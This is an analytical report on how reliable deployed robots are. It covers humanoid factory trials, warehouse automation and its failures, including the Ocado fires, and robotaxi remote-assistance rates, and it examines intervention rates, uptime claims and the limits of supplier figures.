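The running hours and the number of parts loaded give a rough idea of how busy the robots were. Loading 90,000 parts takes 30,000 cycles. At the 84 seconds per cycle that BMW's line required, those would fill about 700 hours, or 56% of the running time. Loading had to take no more than 37 seconds of each cycle, or about 310 hours in total. The 550 running hours beyond the required cycles could have gone on slower work, stoppages or waiting for the line. Running time is therefore a poor measure of productive hours, even in a deployment that went well.

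Figure set targets of more than 99% accuracy and no interventions per shift, where an intervention meant a person pausing or resetting the robot. Assembly Magazine pointed out that Figure published neither result. The two targets are also hard to meet together. A 10-hour shift fits 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot with 99% accuracy could misplace a part in up to four of them. It would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself to finish the shift without an intervention.

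Hardware failed most often in the forearm, which had to fit three directions of movement into a small space without overheating. A circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed this board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03. The company described hardware failures as "minimal" but did not give a number. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reported that BMW was expanding tests at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany.

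Agility Robotics, another American company, has a longer commercial record with its two-legged robot Digit. *Agility Robotics' Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment (2025)* covers a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit mainly lifts totes (plastic storage boxes) from wheeled robots onto a conveyor, and it has also stacked them on the floor.

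Agility announced in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved 100,000 totes. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates the start of that count to June 2024. If the robots worked every weekday in between, they together moved about 270 totes a day, or one every 1.8 minutes of an 8-hour shift. The number of robots is not public. Automated Warehouse's *Digit humanoid from Agility Robotics gets its first official gig* reported only that GXO had a "small fleet". Agility's announcement gives no uptime or intervention rate, so the total is evidence that customers use the robot, but not that it can work unattended.

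The same tracker reports that Digit has worked 8-hour daily shifts since early 2025 at a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a maker of car parts. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary hired seven Digits after a year-long pilot, and Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanoid Deployment* (2026) says they started in April 2026. Their job is to unload totes of car parts from an automated warehouse vehicle. *Toyota contracts seven Agility humanoid robots for Canadian factory (2026)* says Agility intends Digit to work without people nearby, often between two automated lines. At both companies, Digit is used for a narrow job in a space arranged for it.

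### Long public runs

Robot makers have also broadcast long working sessions. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* covers a package-sorting run by Figure. The Chinese company AGIBOT put its G2 robot to work in a factory, as 何 (2026) reported for a Chinese science newspaper in *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！*. It later put the G2 to work in a shop, as described in TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). Xiaomi tested humanoids in its own car factory, according to Maxam (2026) in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*. The companies ran these sessions themselves and appear to have supplied most of the numbers.

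| Company and task | Running time | Output | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure: sorting packages at its headquarters | More than 30 hours | More than 38,000 packages | None, according to Figure |
| AGIBOT: inspecting electronics on a production line, June 2026 | More than 64 hours over six days | 17,625 units | 0.01% of operations |
| AGIBOT: running a convenience store, November 2026 | 24 hours | 1,730 tasks | Two of six robots failed the assessment |
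| Xiaomi: sorting car parts, November 2026 | 8 hours | Not disclosed | No malfunctions reported |

No single robot worked continuously through either run. AGIBOT's six-day run included 64 hours of work, or under 11 hours a day, and used several robots. Figure's run was continuous, but robots handed over to one another, so it tested the team's endurance rather than any one robot's.

A short run without failures also supports only a modest claim about reliability. By the rule of three, 30 failure-free hours at Figure's sorting station give 95% confidence that the mean time between failures is at least 10 hours. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Xiaomi used two robots. Their 16 robot-hours support a minimum of just over 5 hours. The true values may be much higher, but only longer runs could show that.

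A company's count of failures may also leave out some errors. According to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported "zero failures" after more than 30,000 packages. A company that counted only stoppages could report zero failures even if its robots had misplaced some packages.

Xiaomi's robots had reached a 98% success rate by July. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail about ten times in an 8-hour shift. It could still finish the shift "without malfunctions" if it tried again or someone dealt with the missed parts. Neely calls the session an endurance exercise because Xiaomi declined to say how many parts the robots sorted.

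It is also unclear how much people helped the robots. Adcock described Figure's run as autonomous. TechSpot found no information on whether the shop robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human assistance. 何's short report on the factory run gives a success rate but not the number of interventions.

AGIBOT has proposed a measure, the "Worken", that would make some of this visible. It multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and their output compared with a person's (O'Shei, 2026, *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*). Ten robots that each work 8 autonomous hours at half a person's speed would score 10 × 8 × 0.5, or 40, the equivalent of five people's 8-hour shifts. Half speed is realistic, since TechSpot cites a January 2026 report that humanoids worked about half as fast as people.

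O'Shei welcomes the measure because the time a robot spends switched on can include interventions, resets and pauses to let overheated motors cool. He expects arguments over the third number, since a robot's efficiency depends on how narrowly its maker defines the task. Like availability, the score doesn't show how often a robot needs help, so a buyer would still need the intervention rate to decide how many staff to employ.

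### Why a fixed task allows longer runs

AGIBOT's two sessions are the closest to a direct comparison because they used the same model of robot. On the production line, the G2s handled about 275 units an hour, and their 99.99% success rate means one or two failures in the whole run. In the shop, six G2s each completed about 12 tasks an hour, and 683 of the 1,730 tasks were greetings to customers.

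The robots in the shop also faced problems that a production line is designed to prevent. Visitors put obstacles in their way, asked for sugar-free cola instead of regular, and shook a container while a robot was trying to pick up food. During the night, the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left its route and went outside. Another robot was too slow to notice and refill empty shelves. Neither of these last two problems required a part to break, so a robot with a very high MTBF can still fail in these ways.

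In a fenced cell, engineers remove most variation before it reaches the robot. A fixture holds each part in the same position, so the arm can repeat the same movement without having to locate the part. The fence keeps people and stray objects away. If someone crosses the light curtain, the cell stops, so the robot doesn't need to predict the person's movements.

Variation still causes trouble, mostly at the edges of the cell, where parts arrive and people load them. This is why conveyors, clamps and sensors account for so many stops. The same few kinds of stop also tend to recur, and ten categories covered all 460 faults in the South African cell. Sickler recommends logging the program step at which each stop occurs, so that engineers can find recurring problems and adjust the program or the equipment.

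A varied task can go wrong in many more ways, each of them rarer. If every kind of problem stopped a robot once a month, a robot exposed to 10 kinds would stop every three days, and one exposed to 300 kinds would stop ten times a day. Eliminating one kind would cut the first robot's stops by 10% and the second's by only 0.3%. The second robot's engineers would also wait a month, on average, to see each problem once.

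This argument is strongest if engineers have to solve problems one at a time. An AI model trained on varied examples may learn to handle many related situations at once. Xiaomi trained its model on 100,000 hours of real robot data, and the model's failure rate fell from 9.8% in March to 2% in July, a nearly fivefold improvement. Two more improvements of that size would bring it to about 1 failure in 1,200 attempts. At one part a minute, the robot would then fail about once every two and a half shifts. That rate would be for sorting parts in a factory, and it may not carry over to a shop.

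The hardware also differs. A fixed arm draws power from the mains and can't fall over, while a walking robot has to carry its battery, keep its balance, and fit motors, cables and electronics into limbs that move constantly. Figure's forearm failures came from crowding such parts together. O'Shei notes that AGIBOT uses liquid-cooled joints to keep motors from overheating during long periods of work.

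Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that a human shape makes these differences easy to overlook. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, told the magazine that a dancing humanoid can create more misleading expectations than a robot arm making the same movement. People who see a person dance can reasonably assume that the dancer could also clear a table, but they can't assume the same of a robot.

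The most successful humanoid deployments so far have kept many features of the fenced cell. At BMW, a fixture determined where each part had to go, and Digit moves standard boxes between machines. Removing the barriers would let humanoids do more kinds of work, but they would have to slow down or stop for people nearby, which would reduce their output even when they were working correctly. TechSpot reports that South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoids will share factory workspaces with people, under an exemption from the usual barrier rules and with additional safeguards.

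## How reliable is warehouse automation?

A warehouse can standardise its containers, shelves and floors, as a factory does, but not the goods it stores. According to suppliers, robots that only move standard containers run for weeks or months between failures. Robots that handle individual items need help far more often. Independent figures are scarce for both kinds. Most published figures come from companies that sell the equipment, and the most detailed exception is Amazon's count of failures in one of its own warehouses.

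### What stops each kind of system

In a storage grid, robots run on rails above tightly packed stacks of containers and lift out the one holding the item a worker needs. Shuttle systems do a similar job with carriers that run along the levels of a rack. Mobile robots carry containers or shelves across an open floor. Picking arms grasp single items or parcels, and conveyors link all of these.

*Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) lists 26 weaknesses of highly automated warehouses. The MIT researchers drew on 30 interviews, three focus groups, five site visits and more than 200 articles. They explain how these warehouses fail but don't measure how often.

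Robots on a storage grid pass within millimetres of each other, so a slight shift can cause a collision. A robot that breaks down also blocks the others' paths, and nobody can safely walk out to it until the others stop. A retail executive told researchers that in most high-density systems, "when something fails, you have to stop completely and cannot operate".

A former engineer at one manufacturer named poor navigation as the biggest weakness of mobile robots. A robot that loses track of its position may collide with something or go where it shouldn't. Wet floors and extreme temperatures can also affect its performance. Exotec, which makes robots that bring stored goods to workers, also lists worn wheels, sensors that drift out of calibration, misaligned racks and congestion as problems.

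Picking arms can drop or damage items, or pick up two at once. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains why some of these failures are more serious than others. If the item stays in its container undamaged, the robot tries again. An item on the floor may get in the way of other robots or need a person to remove it. If the arm picks up two items, the error passes to the next machine.

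Conveyors are an older and sturdier technology, but a small misaligned sensor can still halt one. Because conveyors link the other machines in series, a stoppage can spread quickly.

### Missions between stops

Exotec publishes two measures that count a robot's missions, or assigned jobs, instead of its hours:

- Mean missions before obstruction (MMBO) is the average number of missions a robot completes before something blocks it, such as traffic.
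- Mean missions before intervention (MMBI) is the average number it completes before a person has to step in.

The two measures help distinguish between causes of problems. A falling MMBO suggests congestion or a blocked picking station, even if the warehouse is still shipping as many orders. A falling MMBI suggests worn parts, drifting sensors or a faulty software update. If output falls while MMBI stays level, the problem may lie outside the robots, such as goods arriving late. Exotec's explanation of the measures includes no values, so a buyer can't use it to compare Exotec's robots with anyone else's.

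Even with a very good MMBI, robots at a large site can make frequent work for staff. If 200 robots each complete 25 missions an hour, together they complete 5,000 missions an hour.

| MMBI | One robot needs help every | The site needs help every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 missions | 40 hours | 12 minutes |
| 5,000 missions | 200 hours | 1 hour |
| 50,000 missions | 2,000 hours | 10 hours |

To have a 95% chance of an 8-hour night without an intervention, this site would need a mean of about 156 hours between interventions, or an MMBI of about 780,000. Each robot would then run continuously for more than three and a half years, on average, before needing an intervention.

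A less busy site needs help less often. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) describes a warehouse where 100 mobile robots completed about 30,000 tasks over several days, or a little over 100 tasks per robot per day. With an MMBI of 5,000, the whole fleet would need help about twice a day. Amazon, by contrast, reports having more than a million robots, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). If each one needed help only once a year, staff would have to attend to about 2,700 a day.

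### What suppliers claim and guarantee

AutoStore's *The new standard in reliable fulfillment*, a sales page from a leading maker of storage grids, advertises 99.8% uptime, a mean time between failures (MTBF) of more than 3,000 hours and recovery in under 5 minutes. The three figures can't all apply to the same thing. A system that fails every 3,000 hours and recovers in 5 minutes is available 99.997% of the time. Its availability would fall to 99.8% only if each failure lasted about six hours.

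One possible explanation is that the MTBF applies to each robot and the uptime to the whole grid. AutoStore also says that some customers have reached "20,000 hours in a single month". A month has at most 744 hours, so that total must combine the hours of at least 27 machines. If a site had about 70 robots and each failed every 3,000 hours on average, a robot would fail somewhere on the site about every 43 hours. If every failure stopped the whole grid for 5 minutes, the grid would be available 99.8% of the time. AutoStore's page doesn't define its terms, so a buyer would need to ask what each figure covers.

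Exotec sales executive Clayton Everhart writes in Automated Warehouse's *Maintenance should be a top concern when implementing warehouse robots* that many maintenance plans guarantee a level of performance and uptime for a monthly or quarterly fee, but he doesn't give any levels. A guarantee is also weaker evidence than a record of actual uptime, because a supplier can promise more than it expects to deliver and include the likely penalties in its fee. The guarantee's coverage depends on how the contract defines downtime, which may exclude power cuts or containers the customer packed badly.

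The available uptime figures for storage grids and shuttles come from suppliers. The interviews by Rodríguez García and colleagues include stops that a robot supplier might exclude from such figures, though they can't confirm or refute the figures themselves. An executive at a consumer goods company said that two of its warehouses had stopped work that year, one after ice destroyed its power connection and the other after it lost its internet connection. An uptime of 99.8% allows 17.5 hours of downtime a year at a site that runs nonstop, so a single day's closure would exceed that limit.

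### Amazon's count of failures

*Stow* (2025) reports on an Amazon robot that puts items away in a working warehouse. The job is hard because the shelves are fabric units divided into small bins, with elastic bands across the front to hold items in. One tool pulls the bands aside while another pushes the existing items together and slides the new one in. Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts.

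In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. Since 86% of the robots' attempts succeeded, they must have made about 260 attempts an hour. The last column of the table is approximate because it multiplies the shares by that rate.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% | 224 |
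| Item not stowed but still in the gripper | 9.31% | 24 |
| Item dropped on the floor | 3.77% | 10 |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | 2 |
| Item damaged | 0.24% | Fewer than 1 |

The robot handles the second outcome itself by sending the item back to be tried again, which takes time but no labour. Drops are more of a problem. Each robot station drops an item on the floor about every six minutes. If the robot can keep working after a drop, it doesn't need help each time, and one person could clear up around several stations at intervals. But the station still can't be left unattended all night. An availability figure would not show this problem, because a robot that drops an item is still running.

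The failure rate is partly Amazon's choice, because its control software allows some risky attempts rather than spending time changing to an emptier shelf unit. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when an item fitted into free space, but only 67% when it had to push other items aside. It also carried on when it detected bands in the way, since 60% of those attempts still worked, though some of the others ended with a band flinging the item out of the bin. Amazon's engineers planned to stop some of these attempts and to cut the share of unproductive ones from 9% to about 3%.

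Other published results for picking robots give the improvement in reliability but not the overall failure rate. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) tested a new method on more than two million picks, in test stations resembling those of Amazon's Robin parcel-handling robots, and reduced pick failures by 20%. With that reduction, a robot that used to fail once in 100 picks would fail once in 125. This would prevent many failures across a large fleet but barely change how long one robot can work alone.

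Amazon's paper *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single degraded station can back up the main conveyor and slow the whole building within minutes. Staff used to find the cause by reading dashboards and working through written procedures, but at one warehouse an AI agent now does this. It has processed roughly 8,000 signals of possible problems and issued 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets.

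The paper gives no period for these counts, so we can't calculate a rate, but alerts about the process outnumbered maintenance tickets by three to one. If most of the alerts concerned the flow of goods rather than broken equipment, this resembles the pattern in car plants, where the equipment around the robot caused most of the stops. Liu and colleagues report early feedback that staff resolve problems several times faster with the agent's help. The agent makes faults easier to find, but someone still has to repair broken parts.

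### How often people help picking arms

Picking arms have improved greatly in a decade. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in that contest handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could handle about 400 an hour with hardly any errors.

Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* gives the supplier's recent figures for its mobile picking robots, which succeed on the first attempt more than 98% of the time. When they fail, a larger AI model on the warehouse's own server plans another attempt, which raises the success rate to more than 99.7%. For the remaining picks, a remote operator guides the robot, or the robot takes the container to a person who picks the item by hand.

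A failure rate of 0.3% is about one fiftieth of the contest winner's, although a supplier's claim about its customers' goods is not directly comparable with a contest result. At that rate, a warehouse making 5,000 robotic picks an hour would still need a person for up to 15 of them, or one every four minutes. Brightpick says the whole system achieves "100% operational success", but that figure includes picks that people complete.

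The success rate also depends on which items the robot attempts. Brightpick points out that robots given harder items may fail more often at first but can still take over more of the work. Conversely, a warehouse can raise its robots' success rate by sending every awkward item straight to a person, which doesn't count as an intervention.

The share of all items that robots pick is therefore just as important. At Luton, one of the British online grocer Ocado's most automated warehouses, robots picked about 40% of the volume in the first half of 2025, according to Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2025* (2025). People would have picked the other 60% even if the robots had never needed help. Ocado had 265 picking arms worldwide then, and Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) lists the arms in 14 warehouses. The 2026 summary doesn't include an intervention rate.

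Plus One Robotics is an American company whose picking arms have made more than two billion picks. Its vice president of operations, Christina Gomez-Terry, told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that designers should plan from the start for a system to last "at least an hour before requiring human intervention". She called this the mean time between failures, the term AutoStore uses for its 3,000 hours. An arm that makes 600 picks an hour would have to succeed on 99.83% of them to average an hour between failures, so Brightpick's 99.7% would fall short at that speed. The hour is a design minimum, not a measured average, but evidently even a supplier with a long record doesn't assume that a system will reach it.

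Much of the help robots need can now be given remotely. Plus One employs remote supervisors, called crew chiefs, who can step in at any hour (Robotics 24/7, *how supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*). They can tell a robot where to grasp a parcel, but they can't pick a parcel up off the floor or replace a broken part.

A three-week trial would not reveal some hardware problems. Gomez-Terry said that hoses tear after about half a million cycles, in different places each time and in ways that engineers can't reproduce in a laboratory. At 600 picks an hour, an arm would reach that in five weeks of nonstop work. The graphics processors that analyse camera images last four years or less, and they become incompatible with some versions of the software.

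She also explained why automation can seem less reliable than the workers it replaces. People work around badly packed goods and other procedural faults without mentioning them, while a machine may stop every time. Fixing the procedure prevents the stops and can speed up the manual lines too. But she expects the machines to need human help for years, because people will keep packing boxes and pallets unpredictably.

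None of these sources reports the same measure of intervention rate for several years in a row. Performance has clearly improved since the first picking contest, but it is unclear how quickly, and the 2026 figures still come from the suppliers themselves.

### Faults that close a whole site

Warehouse machines depend on shared control software, so a software fault can stop machines that are working properly. Rodríguez García and colleagues cite a November 2024 ransomware attack on the software supplier Blue Yonder. The attack disrupted the system that the British supermarket chain Morrisons used to manage fresh food, and most of the affected warehouses had to return to manual work. Many storage grids can't switch to manual work, because people can't reach the goods without the robots. The researchers also note that Ocado's central control system runs in Amazon's cloud, with no backup on site.

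Companies can protect themselves by paying for backups. Some pharmaceutical companies told researchers that they keep three copies of critical systems and equip their warehouses with two power connections, batteries, diesel generators and two telecoms providers.

Two fires at Ocado warehouses show how much damage a single physical fault can do. The first began at Andover, in southern England, on 5 February 2019. The building held two storage grids, each about 120 by 80 metres and not designed for people to enter. Hampshire's fire service put the number of robots at over 500 in one report and over 1,000 in another.

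Euronews (2019) reported the conclusion that Ocado, its insurer and the fire service reached about the cause. An electrical fault in an early model of battery charger, at the edge of the grid, set fire to the plastic lid of a robot. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs what followed from security cameras:

- **1:41 a.m.** The fire started. The automatic detection system, which samples the air for smoke, did not detect it.
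- **2:15 a.m.** An engineer saw the fire, and staff tried to put it out themselves.
- **2:26 a.m.** The sprinklers came on. Staff later turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly.
- **About 2:40 a.m.** Staff, who had turned the sprinklers back on, called the fire service, an hour after the fire began.

Firefighters from seven services spent four days on the fire and could not save the building. Plastic containers burn fiercely, and tightly packed stacks let little water through. According to Rodríguez García and colleagues, the insurer also criticised the procedure for shutting down the robots, which had kept running as the fire spread. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service concluded in its *Presentation* (2019) that the late call and the sprinkler shut-off had contributed to the fire's growth. A fault in the robot started the fire, but failures of detection and human judgement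 helped it destroy the site.

Ocado Group says the warehouse reopened two years after the fire. The original site had processed 30,000 orders a week, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire*, but the rebuilt one was handling about 20,000 in mid-September 2021, more than two and a half years after the fire.

Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) puts the 2019 cost of losing the warehouse at £111.8 million, including the value of the assets lost. The company also lost about 10% of its sales capacity, and another 10% that it had expected to grow into. Insurance covered much of the damage. For rebuilding and lost business, Ocado recognised insurance income of £23.8 million in 2019, £99.9 million in 2020 and £78.6 million in 2021, or about £202 million in total. Its other warehouses kept working, and its retail sales still grew by 10.3% in 2019.

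The second fire, at Erith in south-east London on 16 July 2021, did far less damage. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that three robots collided on the grid and that the fire damaged less than 1% of it. Ocado credits fire-safety measures, many of which it introduced after Andover. Within three days, vans were again delivering orders from the site, though other warehouses had prepared them, and the grid was fulfilling orders within a week.

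According to Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021), the company kept extra safety measures in place and did not expect to regain full capacity until the end of November, four and a half months after the fire. It estimated that it had lost about 300,000 orders, worth £35 million in revenue, by the end of August. That total includes orders it cancelled in the first week and orders it could not accept while capacity was low. After insurance, Ocado expected a net cost of about £10 million.

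Two fires are too few to estimate how often a grid will burn, but they show how much a rare event can change average uptime. A grid with 99.8% uptime is down for 17.5 hours a year. The week-long closure at Erith equals almost ten years of that downtime, and the two-year closure at Andover equals a thousand years of it.

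## How often do robotaxis need help or leave service?

A robotaxi works without the fences, fixtures and standard containers that help factory and warehouse robots. When it meets something unfamiliar, it can drive on, ask a remote worker for advice, or stop and wait for someone to come. The main US operators refuse to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Outsiders can only estimate the rate from staffing figures, ride records, and cases where cars blocked roads or regulators restricted them.

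### What the operators keep secret

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote workers to the driverless-truck operator Aurora and six developers of driverless cars: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote workers help the vehicles, per mile or per trip, and how often that help changes what a vehicle does. All seven companies refused to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

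*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states only that the frequency "varies". In their own letters to Markey, Waymo called its rate a trade secret, and May Mobility objected that companies don't measure the rate in a standard way, so published numbers could mislead.

May Mobility's point is reasonable because companies can define a request very broadly. Waymo's software requests advice in ambiguous situations even when it could confidently proceed without it. The company says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Other requests are simple checks on whether the car is occupied or clean. Waymo could therefore have a high request rate but a low rate of true interventions. Publishing both rates would avoid the confusion.

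Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, without giving numbers. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and steering around things. These percentages don't show how the total number of requests changed. It fell by almost 90% if the other kinds of request stayed as common as before, but it could also have stayed the same if the other kinds became about nine times as common.

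Six of the seven companies say they offer only remote assistance, in which a worker gives advice but the vehicle controls its own movement. The seventh, Tesla, also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its workers can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, which avoids sending someone to fetch it. They can also reboot the car's systems or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. If remote advice doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send staff to the car.

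Remote workers can also give a car wrong information. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information, although all seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. A count of interventions would include that exchange as an answered request, without showing that the answer was wrong.

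### Why disengagement reports don't fill the gap

Since 2014, California has published records of disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control of a test vehicle because of a technical failure or another concern. People often treat miles per disengagement as a measure of how well a company's cars drive.

*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026) explains why the figure can't measure a working robotaxi service. The department requires these reports only for testing, so a company doesn't have to file them for rides it gives the public under a deployment permit. The department also says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Companies may test on different roads, and a cautious safety driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one.

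The definition doesn't suit a driverless car either. No safety driver is there to take over, so a car that can't handle a situation contacts a remote worker or stops. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered just over 9 million test miles across all companies. Waymo's nationwide fleet now drives that far in little more than two weeks. The department plans to replace disengagements with other measures, including a count of immobilised vehicles that would also cover deployed services.

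### What Waymo's staffing implies

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that in February, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That staffing level amounts to 70 × 168, or 11,760, agent-hours a week, so each agent-hour supported roughly 340 miles and 34 rides.

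To convert this into a rate of help, we would also need to know how long a session with an agent lasts and what share of their time agents are busy. Waymo has published neither. If a session took one minute and agents were busy half the time, each agent would handle 30 sessions an hour, which is one session every 11 miles, or nearly one per ride. If agents were busy only 5% of the time, there would be one session every 113 miles, or every 11 rides.

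Both inputs are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows the estimated miles between sessions.

| Assumed session length | Agents busy 50% of the time | Agents busy 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3 miles | 28 miles |
| 1 minute | 11 miles | 113 miles |
| 5 minutes | 57 miles | 567 miles |

Waymo says an exchange typically lasts "only seconds", which favours the first two rows. But the 70 agents include a team that handles collisions, speaks to police and arranges towing, and those jobs probably take much longer. The share of time that agents are busy is harder to guess, but it is probably well below 100%, because a service that promises an answer within seconds has to keep spare agents waiting. Agents may also spend time on requests that the car resolves before they finish, so sessions are likely to be more frequent than interventions.

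Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi subsidiary, disclosed a rate in November 2023, after California had suspended its driverless permits. The company said its cars sent a request for remote help every four to five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said they were receiving help 2–4% of the time. At an assumed 12 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 minutes to drive 4.5 miles, and 2–4% of that is roughly 30 to 50 seconds, so one minute is a reasonable guess for the length of a session. Cruise's request rate is a poor guide to Waymo's because Cruise's cars ran on older software and drove mostly on busy city streets.

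Even the longest interval in the table is too short for a car to work without remote staff. At 20 miles an hour, 567 miles takes about 28 hours, which gives a car about a 75% chance of completing an 8-hour shift without a session. A 95% chance would require an average of 156 hours, or more than 3,000 miles, between sessions. At one session every 11 miles, the chance of completing a shift without one would be less than one in a million.

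By the same figures, the service uses little remote labour. Waymo has 70 agents on duty for its whole fleet, whereas 3,000 taxis would need 3,000 drivers on each shift. Waymo says the agents are a small part of the workforce that keeps the cars running, which also includes mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and depot managers. A staffing estimate for remote help leaves out this physical work.

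### Rides completed and miles driven empty

Passengers care more about whether a car arrives than about how often it needs help. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data* summarises the quarterly figures Waymo files with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides in the state. Waymo fulfilled 95.9% of requested trips in the first quarter of 2025, 95.0% in the second, 95.3% in the third and 95.5% in the fourth. Requests grew by 40% in the fourth quarter, to 3.9 million, so the service kept pace with demand.

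About 175,000 requests still went unfulfilled in that quarter. A request can fail because no car is free, the rider gives up waiting, or the car gets stuck, and the fulfilment rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also counts a ride as fulfilled no matter how much remote help the car needed. The rate is therefore a fair measure of service, but it can't show whether a car is reliable or can drive without human help. Riders made 13 complaints per 100,000 completed trips, which suggests that few trips went badly wrong, although many dissatisfied passengers never complain.

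The state's data are more useful for measuring productive work. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* analysed 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Companies had redacted much of the public record, but the monthly mileage was visible. Waymo's cars carried a passenger for about 54% of their miles and drove the rest while waiting for a request or travelling to a pick-up.

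The share was 36% in the first month of commercial service and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025, even as the number of trips kept rising. Growth made the fleet more efficient in other ways. Empty driving fell from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, and by the end of 2025 cars waited about 18 minutes between trips, compared with an average of nearly 29 minutes over the whole period.

Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ride-hailing cars with human drivers also drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger, close to Waymo's recent 43–45%. Robotaxis still have to drive to the next customer, and they may add empty miles if they have nowhere to park. Streetsblog SF (2026), reporting on an analysis of how robotaxis would affect New York traffic, wrote that robotaxis in California spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and that spaces would be harder to find in New York.

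Waymo's 3,000 vehicles nationwide drive four million miles a week, or about 1,330 miles each (190 a day). That is roughly 69,000 miles a year per vehicle, about three quarters of the 90,000 that Tesla assumed in 2019. If a car averages 20 miles an hour, it drives for about 67 hours a week. If the California share applies nationwide, it carries passengers for about 36 of those hours. Musk's later estimate that an autonomous car would be in use for 50 to 55 hours a week is between these two figures.

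These are averages over the whole fleet, so they include cars in the depot for charging, cleaning or repair, and perhaps some that were not yet carrying the public. A slower average speed would increase the hours. Either way, much of the gap between 36 hours and the 168 in a week probably comes from weak demand at night and the distance between customers, which better hardware would not change.

Tesla's service is harder to assess. In June 2026, Insurance Journal reported long waits and stalled rides. The long waits may only mean that Tesla had too few cars. Its fleet numbered 59, a figure Tesla had not disclosed before new rules made it public in May. The stalled rides are more direct evidence about reliability, but without a count of them, nobody can compare Tesla's rate with Waymo's.

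The safety monitors in Tesla's cars make the record even less informative about how the cars would perform alone, because these employees can prevent a mistake before the car fails or asks for help. By July 2026, paying customers had travelled about 85% of their miles with a monitor, based on mileage reported by BNN Bloomberg. Driving without monitors has since grown quickly, and in its best week in October, Tesla's fleet drove more miles without a monitor than it had in total by July.

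### When cars leave service

The most visible failures involve many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's electric cars were caught in heavy traffic after the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Witnesses saw cars stand still for up to 20 minutes. Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear the cars.

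This was a common-cause failure that also lengthened the repairs, because the traffic jam that drained the batteries delayed the people coming to remove the cars. The opposite kind of failure also occurred that evening, when two Waymo cars drove over small fireworks in the street and caught fire. The passenger in one got out unhurt, and the other car was empty.

Cars can also leave service because their operator or a regulator restricts the conditions they drive in. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, explains that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), Waymo had no permanent remedy at first, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. The tighter limits reduced the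 risk by keeping cars out of service more often in bad weather.

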